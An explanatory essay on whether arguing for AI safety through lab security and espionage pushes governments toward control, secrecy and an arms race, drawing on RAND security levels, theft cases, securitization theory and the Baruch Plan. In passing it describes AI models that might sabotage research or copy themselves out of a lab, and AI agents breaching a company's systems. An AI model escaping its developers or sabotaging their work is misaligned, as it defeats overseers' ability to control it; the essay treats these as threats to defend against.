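# Does framing AI safety as lab security and counter-espionage push AI toward state control, secrecy and an arms race?

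## What securitization means and what lab security protects

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or the systems' own behavior. One part of it is lab security, the measures an AI company takes to keep outsiders and its own staff from stealing or tampering with its models, code and research secrets. Some advocates use a security framing, which means they argue for AI safety mainly in terms of theft, espionage and rival states, above all China.

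Critics of the security framing predict that it will lead to government control of AI companies, perhaps even nationalization, where the state owns or directly runs AI development. They also predict secrecy, military control, and a race in which the United States and China each neglect safety for fear that the other will win. And they think the framing causes people who work on AI safety to lose their neutrality. To judge these predictions, we need to know what there is to steal, how well companies guard it, and what the critics mean when they call an issue "securitized".

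### What there is to steal

Training a large AI model produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and whoever has the file can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organization, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* why a copy is worth nearly as much as the original. The weights are the end product of expensive computing, data and research. Estimates at the time put training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might work out from the weights, and computing power to run the model. Running a model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of a word on average).

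A stolen copy of a model is in one way more useful to a thief than access through the company's online service. The company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts on its service, but it can't supervise the copy or take it back. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The thief doesn't get the developer's staff, its chips or its ability to build the next model, so the copy loses value as newer models appear. Guarding the weights serves no purpose for an open-weight model, because anyone may download them.

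Lab security also protects research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines these as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights let a thief use one model immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

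Secrets are also harder to protect than weights. The weights of a frontier model (one at or near the most advanced level of its time) fill terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers. A technique may fit into a few sentences, and it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, the important idea behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The main defense is therefore to limit who knows what, which affects researchers' daily work far more than locking up a server does.

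Distillation reproduces some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. Someone puts many questions to the model through its public interface, collects the answers and trains another model on them. RAND's 2024 study lists distillation among its 38 attack routes because it covers mimicry of weights as well as copying. That grouping makes sense for a security team, but it can mislead in politics, where "they stole our AI" may mean a break-in or a customer who violated the terms of service. Isolating the weights does little against distillation as long as the model answers the public, so the company has to limit queries and look for suspicious patterns in them.

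### The five security levels

RAND based its security scale on five classes of attacker, sorted by skill, money and infrastructure. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, it estimated which attack routes each class could use, then asked what it would take to stop them. Each level of the scale includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
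|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Ordinary cloud security, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Industry best practice throughout, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat program |
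| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defense |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to Top Secret, eight independent layers |

The higher security levels are defined with less confidence. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the two highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would ever be much of an obstacle to a top state's best effort.

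RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would likely take help from the national security community. One reason is the scale of the opponent. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies, is designed to counter attacks by roughly 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. These attackers would have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and infrastructure that a state has built over decades.

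Companies also lack information about the attacks they face. RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans from the public record will underestimate the threat. Thiergart and colleagues propose a five-tier vetting scheme for employees as the closest a private firm can get to government security clearances, but they leave open whether that is close enough. If it isn't, companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

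Government help can take many forms, most of which stop well short of ownership. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach the top level, SL5. Thiergart and colleagues borrow government rules for secure facilities but let a company's own security chief certify the building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built SL5 site for running finished models, which requires limiting connectivity and keeping the software fixed.

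### Where companies stand

In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* placed every AI company below SL3. By mid-2026, a policy commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, placed the leading companies at roughly SL3. Both are estimates, not audit results. If the later estimate is right, the leading companies have a fair chance of stopping criminals and insiders but no assurance of stopping a state.

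The commentary also lists security lapses at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model the company had not yet announced, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began a limited release. The commentary mentions no copying of weights in these incidents, but attackers without the resources of an intelligence service could exploit such lapses.

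Anthropic hopes to keep its most powerful models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) as of October 19, but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices, though without matching physical protection, and planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon.

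SL5 may arrive after it is needed. Thiergart and colleagues want it to be available by 2028 or 2029, mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic finds it plausible that its systems could do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends security of roughly SL4 across the industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and once they can automate AI research. The company will not commit to this unilaterally. It reasons that if careful developers stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. The policy also says that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This matters for the argument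 about rival states because it suggests that how much security a lab needs depends partly on agreements outside the lab.

Lab security protects against insiders as well as foreign spies. Thiergart and colleagues treat AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as insider threats, and find that the defenses against them overlap substantially with those against states. Anthropic's recommendations also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive. A company could justify most of an SL5 facility on these grounds without reference to China.

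### How an issue becomes securitized

The critics take their vocabulary from international relations, chiefly from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In this theory, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the theory to American debates about AI.

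Suppose a national security adviser tells Congress that a rival state is about to steal the weights of an American model, that the country may not survive the loss, and that the government must take over the developer's data centers at once. The adviser is the securitizing actor, someone with enough authority for the claim to count. The theft is the claimed existential threat. The nation is the referent object, the thing that supposedly needs protection. Congress is the audience, and the takeover is the extraordinary measure. If Congress doesn't accept the claim, the adviser has made only a securitizing move, because securitization requires the audience's acceptance.

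The referent object need not be a nation. When it is something larger, such as all of humanity, theorists speak of macrosecuritization.

Gideon Futerman, a critic of the security framing, illustrates the theory with two ways of killing foreigners. One country builds a coal plant near its border, and the air pollution kills ten people a year in the country next door. Nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the first country instead fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a live option. The body count points one way and the response goes the other. What differs is whether people already understand the harm as an attack. (The missile also shows intent and might be the first of many, so the contrast isn't perfectly clean. It does show that deaths alone do not make something a security matter.)

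A securitized threat can still be real. The missile in the example kills five people. Spies have got into American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which RAND cites as organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain, calling an issue securitized means that someone has persuaded people to see it as a threat to survival. Showing that it is one takes separate evidence.

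Talk of security also comes in milder forms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish a language of threat, which names an enemy and can justify secrecy and unconstrained action, from a language of risk, which calls for precautions and safety margins. They place President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly in the second group, although it invoked national security. They also counted how often themes appeared together across 25 texts from American agencies, technical organizations and news media. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once, while "risk" appeared with "regulation" 66 times and with "militarization" 27 times. This fits the critics' suspicion that talk of enemies accompanies military responses, but the sample is small and hand-picked, and a count of themes cannot show that the words produced the policies.

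### Telling the causes apart

At least three things might lead a government to tighten its control over AI. One is the practice of protecting models, which can bring officials into a company that needs their vetting or intelligence. Another is the security framing, the public argument about theft and rivals. The third is what the models can do. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) gives an example of the third, describing how the reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed governments, was pushing American policy toward centralized control. A government that learns a model can break into important computer systems has a reason to act even if nobody has mentioned stolen weights.

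The three overlap. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that securitization can happen through practice as well as speech, when institutions treat something as a threat. A company that puts its researchers behind shielded walls under rules modeled on Top Secret facilities may lead officials to see AI as a weapons program, whatever it says publicly. More dangerous capabilities also reinforce the framing, since losing the model would be more alarming.

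For each effect that critics fear, it helps to ask whether the framing came first, whether decision-makers cited theft or rivals, and whether some other cause would have produced the effect without the framing.

Timing can more easily rule out the security framing as the cause of a policy than show that it was the cause. If officials settled a policy before anyone made the argument to them, the argument didn't produce it. But warnings about weight theft have circulated since at least 2024, so they precede almost any new government policy on AI, whether or not they influenced it. Stated reasons are better evidence. An order that names foreign espionage and sets rules against it suggests that the framing had an influence, while one that mentions only cyberattacks on hospitals suggests that it didn't. Even so, officials sometimes give a popular reason in place of the real one, or classify the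 real one.

The hardest question is whether another cause would have been enough, because answering it means judging what would have happened without the framing. Other possible causes include a model's abilities, an actual theft, a war and ordinary commercial lobbying. Comparisons help where they exist, such as a government that imposed the same controls without a campaign about spies, or two governments that faced the same model but heard different arguments. The answer also depends on which part of a decision one is trying to explain. A dangerous model may be enough to explain why a government intervened at all, while the framing explains why it chose classification over a published safety standard.

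## Why AI safety came to be argued in terms of theft and espionage

Some people adopted the security framing because they think a theft would undo all their other work on AI safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he warned that American companies guarded their work so poorly that they were in effect building advanced AI for the Chinese government. Much of his argument is about national power, but parts of it should worry even readers who don't care which country wins.

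### What a theft would undo

A thief who has a model's weights is free of the developer's supervision and can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Aschenbrenner argues that if a terrorist group or a rogue state can steal the weights, all the developer's precautions are useless. He also wants labs to build and test their most powerful systems on isolated computers, so that a system with dangerous aims of its own can't escape.

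His other argument is that theft would leave less time for safety work. Suppose an American lab has a model that can do the work of AI researchers, and the lab is a year or two ahead of anyone in China. Chinese spies then copy the weights. Even if China's labs were far behind, they can now run many copies of the model to design better ones, and the American lead shrinks to a month or two. With the longer lead, the lab could have spent an extra six months making sure its next system would stay under control, but now it doesn't have that time. Aschenbrenner expects China to skip such precautions and the United States to feel forced to race as well.

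The argument about safeguards holds regardless of who the thief is or who is ahead, but the argument about time depends on the leader being willing to use its lead for safety and on the lead being long enough to be worth protecting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures suggesting that the lead is short. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri attributes this mostly to cheaper training, open research and researchers changing jobs, none of which would be stopped by securing the model weights. Aschenbrenner could reply that leaked secrets would also narrow the gap, and the figures can't show whether they did.

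Strong security also slows a lab down. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that defenses able to stop a state would greatly slow all of a lab's work, including safety research. Aschenbrenner argues that a country is better off working at 90% of full speed and keeping its secrets than working at full speed and having every result stolen. But a company that slows down by 10% on its own falls behind its American competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to act first.

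This is why his argument for better security becomes an argument for a much larger state role. The government, unlike a company, can threaten leakers with prison. He also cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of a successful Chinese theft to below 10%.

Aschenbrenner's historical precedent is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could help sustain a chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish. German physicists then measured graphite wrongly, had no published result to check against, and turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb project. If he is right, withholding the result mattered a great deal, but Fermi withheld it because a colleague asked him to, so the story supports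 discretion more than government control.

### Why officials might listen

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, who has written a book on the harms of government secrecy, nevertheless wants some AI research treated as a state secret. His *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to require companies to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but points out that it doesn't prevent espionage.

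He proposes tiered rules that would leave low-risk models unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to run safety evaluations, disclose information about them and keep the weights secret. For the most dangerous models, he wants government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff and classified development methods. He doubts that this requires a full Manhattan Project.

Arnold openly acknowledges that Republicans, who controlled the White House and Congress, disliked regulation, but that defense-minded lawmakers were already holding hearings on Chinese theft of American technology. In his view, these lawmakers might back strict rules for AI if the rules were presented as protection against China, especially if the government shared the cost. Under his plan, lawmakers who voted for measures against Chinese spies would also be voting for mandatory safety evaluations,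 which explains much of the framing's appeal to people who mainly care about safety.

In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) opposes the framing but calls it essentially the only effective way to win bipartisan support for government spending on AI. That support may not extend to safety, however. Arnold praises the bipartisan Advanced AI Security Readiness Act as a first step. He says the bill asks the National Security Agency for a guide to protecting sensitive AI systems against intruders. His description of the bill does not include the safety evaluations in his own plan.

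### What spies and intruders have taken

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of trade secrets to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. A rival could use them to build better machines for training its own models, but could not run Google's models because Ding took no weights.

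The theft took little skill. Aschenbrenner, citing the indictment, writes that Ding pasted the files into a note-taking program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. He was also planning a company in China and had applied to a government program in Shanghai that recruits technical talent.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official said Ding had acted on behalf of the Chinese government. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's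 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported.

Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The case is good evidence that an insider can steal from a well-defended company without much trouble, but it is now weak evidence of a Chinese intelligence operation.

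On October 9, 2026, in a more recent case that doesn't involve China, the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer who worked at OpenAI. According to the criminal complaint described in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room, where the company discusses research, product plans and its dealings with governments. OpenAI's security team allegedly found a similar recorder in the engineer's bag.

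Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that the engineer's wife and son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). A judge denied bail, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights. If the allegations are true, the spy was after conversations, which server security would not have protected, and had foreign contacts in a country friendly to the United States.

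The same month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and had not reached model weights or source code. Companies often keep payroll and messaging apart from the machines that hold their models, so access to one doesn't mean access to the other. Still, a small startup got into a leading AI company's systems, and internal messages can contain research secrets.

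No company or government has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a frontier model. The leaks that RAND counted by 2024 show that weights can be leaked, but a leak need not involve a spy. Meta had shared its LLaMA model only with selected researchers, but the weights appeared online in March 2023, and Abiri notes that a family of derivative models followed. An intruder who breached OpenAI the same year got internal details about AI development.

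Some people think worse has already happened. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. Arnold, drawing on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, writes that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including model weights. Both are judging what China could do, and neither cites a specific theft. They may still be right, since officials told RAND that most top-level state attacks never become public. But the cases on record mostly support protection against insiders and ordinary hackers, which a lab needs regardless of what China does.

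### From "safety" to "security"

The companies' language began to change before most of these cases came to light. Werner wrote in August 2024 that over the previous two years, leading labs had shifted from promising to benefit all of humanity toward warning about what would happen if China developed advanced AI first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, combined such a warning with a call for huge investment in computing infrastructure.

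In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Safety covers harm in general, while security usually implies an attacker, and the institute's new mission centered on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It feared that the institute would neglect AI systems that fail without being attacked, for example while running a power grid.

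The objection was to a mission statement, and the institute's later work was broader. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The new name also had little to do with theft, since none of the four harms listed above involves a foreign state copying a model's weights. The renaming is better evidence that "security" had become the more welcome word than that officials had accepted the argument about espionage.

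American companies meanwhile used security to argue for fewer rules. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It said individual states' AI laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly on security grounds. Abiri cites these submissions as examples of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government gives up oversight to gain speed and plans to restore it after winning the race.

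Abiri argues that this bargain makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers down, and arriving first adds more security than rushing removes. Anthropic's submission fits his account less well. The company asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

So fear of China can justify opposite policies. People who fear that China will steal American models have a reason to put more controls on the labs, while those who fear that it will build better ones have a reason to remove controls. In August 2025, Arnold complained that Washington had chosen fewer controls, celebrating a light-touch plan while the labs remained vulnerable to spies.

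Companies were using the China argument years before safety advocates talked about weight theft, so it would be wrong to blame this on the advocates. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A milder version of the bargain has also appeared in China, where, according to Abiri, regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their 2023 rules for generative AI, apparently to help domestic firms, but kept political controls on content. Companies that want fewer rules and governments that want strong industries will point to a rival whether or not anyone has mentioned stolen weights.

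### Whether the predictions fulfil themselves

Critics suspect that people who predict a security takeover of AI help to bring it about. Futerman accuses Aschenbrenner of this in *Against Aschenbrenner*. The policy writer Anton Leicht developed the charge into a broader argument in 2025, soon after *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that great powers deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht uses "securitisation" more loosely than the scholars who coined it. For him, AI becomes more securitized whenever capabilities, or decisions about them, move from civilian and commercial hands to the national security establishment, so even a small defense contract counts as a step.

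Prominent people say that the government will soon take charge of advanced AI, and others adapt to that prediction. Researchers recast their proposals in security terms, funders pay for security work, and staff draft policies for a government-led world. Discussion shifts from whether the security establishment should take over to how it should do so. Each change makes the prediction look more accurate, and eventually the government acts on plans that exist only because everyone expected it to act.

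Leicht thinks the people making these predictions have something to gain. Leading labs could use security requirements and close ties with the government to keep out newcomers who can't manage either. Defense firms could win decades-long contracts. Safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans, who had little interest in regulating a commercial product but might want a strategic weapon to be reliable. He also suspects that some people say "the government will step in" when they mean only that AI will be very important.

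These motives don't show that the predictions are wrong, and Leicht concedes that he may be underestimating the threat. The motives also fit some of the evidence better than the rest. In their Action Plan submissions, the labs asked for what he would expect, such as partnerships and classified intelligence about threats. These requests stop short of nationalization, which would take the companies from their owners. A lab that wants protection from competitors has reason to encourage some government involvement but resist a takeover.

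Leicht's own evidence also counts against a strong form of the prophecy. In early 2025, well after *Situational Awareness* appeared, he saw little sign that Washington was treating AI as a national security issue. Known military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defense budget, and he found no evidence that the Pentagon was hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing capacity for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks, although OpenAI was stressing geopolitics.

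Leicht had good explanations for this restraint. Investors were already paying for progress, competition kept the companies moving, and Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the government to stay out. He thought an outside shock could end the restraint.

In the months that followed, the language of theft and espionage spread faster than the controls. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states. The ban's supporters warned of losing to China, but it never became law. Talk of a Chinese threat was apparently not enough to bring in the security establishment that year.

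The Stimson Center describes pressure for central control that arose in 2026 in reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model. That looks more like the shock Leicht allowed for than the slow build-up of expectations he warned about. Mythos alone may have been enough to create this pressure, in which case the earlier warnings were not a self-fulfilling prophecy. Two years of warnings may still have affected which measures officials chose.

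A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Aschenbrenner urged the labs to improve their security early, warning that the government would otherwise panic and impose a far harsher regime. If the labs had believed him and acted, officials would have had less reason to take over, and his forecast would have looked wrong.

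## Whether a threat to the nation displaces a threat to humanity

Critics of the security framing also argue that if governments see AI mainly as something China might steal, they will pay less attention to the danger that AI could harm everyone, and will find it harder to cooperate against that danger. The theory behind this argument comes largely from the political scientist Nathan Sears, who wrote the dissertation *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*.

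### Why states fail to protect humanity

Sears asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers that could destroy civilization, when they readily take it against one another. There is no world government to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so such action depends on whether the great powers agree that there is one.

Leaders hear two competing accounts of a technology that endangers humanity. In one, the technology itself is the threat, and states should protect humanity by restraining themselves together. In the other, a rival state is the threat, and the nation should protect itself by getting ahead. Sears says macrosecuritization fails when someone with a legitimate claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's survival and proposes a way out, but states do too little to reduce the danger. He thinks this happens when leaders fear the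 rival more than they fear the danger to humanity.

In his theory, which fear prevails depends on three variables. The first is how stable the distribution of power is, since a state that sees others catching up has more reason to worry about them. The second is the power and interests of the people in each country who try to persuade the government, such as generals and scientists. The third is what political leaders believe about the threats.

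Sears studied three cases closely: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI from 2014 onward. He looked at several others in less detail, including climate change and the hole in the ozone layer.

### The failure to control the atomic bomb

Efforts to avert a nuclear arms race began before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and start negotiating international control. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impact, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), his main effect was to make Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

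The idea gained support after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. That November, scientists who had built the first bombs founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). In December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

The most detailed plan came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, led the drafting. He and his colleagues didn't believe inspections alone could prevent cheating, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every facility with military uses. It would supply countries with reactor fuel treated to make it unusable in bombs, though such treatment later proved impossible.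 It would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness than on punishment and therefore depended on Soviet cooperation.

While the committee was at work, in February 1946, the American press reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets. This is the nearest historical parallel to today's warnings about weight theft. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a major drop in public and official support for international control. Even some scientists withdrew their support, as rumors spread that Congress would investigate their colleagues. The news also helped those who wanted the military to run atomic research at home. The leak may have come from one of them, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan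 Project, or from the FBI. Groves later played down the importance of the spying.

Most Americans, however, already wanted to keep the bomb secret before the scare. In polls from September 1945, about 70% opposed sharing the secret, although 90% expected other countries to build a bomb soon anyway. Despite the scare, the committee finished its report in March.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American proposal. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The speech was about saving humanity, but Baruch had changed the plan in ways that protected the American position. The Soviet Union would first have to open its uranium resources to a survey, while the United States would give up nothing comparable. No country could use its Security Council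 veto to escape punishment, which might include atomic attack.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, recognized that the Soviets had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch wanted them to disclose information about both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. All states would destroy their atomic bombs within three months, which in practice meant the United States would. The veto would remain, and each country would set its own penalties for violations. Historians doubt the Soviet government expected anyone to accept this. By the middle of the year both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted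 to a veto.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The 2026 forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts that the UN dissolved its commission in 1952 and that a much weaker agency took up partial controls in 1957.

Sears's variables fit this history well. The balance of power was unstable because the American monopoly was bound to end. Groves, the best-placed domestic advocate, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, and he could dismiss critics because they hadn't seen his secret information. Truman lost interest in international control once he concluded that concessions wouldn't work on Stalin.

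But a different framing probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had more than enough causes to fail, and that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. The Soviet government would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its survival. American planners also wanted the bomb because they had too few troops to defend Europe.

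### Where states did act

Sears counted some partial successes, including those on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear nonproliferation and biological weapons. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The chemicals were not weapons, so a country that gave them up had little to fear from one that didn't.

Biological weapons are a harder case because a state that keeps them can threaten one that doesn't. Still, the United States renounced its own in 1969, confident that its nuclear arsenal could deter an attack, and a 1972 treaty banned them for every state that joined. The treaty included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons program after signing. These two successes suggest that states cooperate when doing so barely weakens their security, whichever framing they use.

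Nonproliferation is better evidence for Sears, since Washington and Moscow cooperated on it during the Cold War, though it let both keep their own weapons. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) counts every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons as a failure, so scholars of the same history disagree about what counts as success.

Governments also fail to address threats to humanity for reasons that don't depend on one great power fearing another. Futerman, who relies heavily on Sears, attributes the slow response to climate change partly to its long time horizon, the lack of a simple remedy and a well-funded campaign to spread doubt.

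*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why nuclear weapons were so hard to give up. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. Truman only half believed the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was clear, states had built military plans and alliances around the weapons. Nuclear deterrence also appears to make major wars rarer, but if it ever fails, the resulting war would be far worse. The chance of failure in any one year may be small, so each generation gets the protection and leaves most of the risk to later ones.

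AI might follow the same path if each new model brings profits or military advantage while the risk in any given year looks low. Commercial profits alone could cause this, even without a foreign rival. But the lock-in argument suggests that framing matters most early on, before governments and companies have organized themselves around a technology.

### Futerman's case against *Situational Awareness*

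In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner tells the kind of story that Sears blamed for past failures. Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and 6 of "humanity". The word "existential" appears seven times, but it clearly refers to the risk that AI poses to humanity only once and describes a race with China three times. Aschenbrenner also writes that the scenario that most keeps him up at night is China or another adversary stealing the weights of an AI that can do AI research.

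The counts show where Aschenbrenner put his emphasis, but not what his readers did as a result. Futerman's better argument is that the long lead Aschenbrenner wants, partly for safety's sake, would be hard to use. Government officials would have to convince themselves that national survival depends on staying ahead to gain that lead, and then stop believing this in order to slow down.

He cites two cases in which the security establishment thought it was in a race when it wasn't. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War American officials worried about a "missile gap" that didn't exist. Two examples chosen to make a point don't establish a rule, but they are enough that Aschenbrenner needs to explain who would order the slowdown.

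Futerman does not object to lab security itself. He thinks companies and governments can restrict access to model weights and improve cybersecurity through normal politics. In a later reply to a reader, he was less sure that better security was desirable, because a country that can't protect its models has less to gain from racing.

### Whether the framing causes the failure

Stephen Clare, commenting on the essay, objected that Futerman neglected incentives by treating the choice as one between narratives. Aschenbrenner had dismissed a treaty because whoever broke it and built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could gain a decisive advantage, and each side would fear that the other was about to do so. Calling AI a threat to humanity wouldn't remove the temptation to break the treaty.

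Futerman admitted he had missed this passage, and replied that the conclusion depends on what states want. If they care more about avoiding defeat than about dominating others, they might prefer a stable balance to a race that neither could be sure of winning. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation, but said Futerman still had to show that the security framing was more dangerous than trying for an agreement that might collapse.

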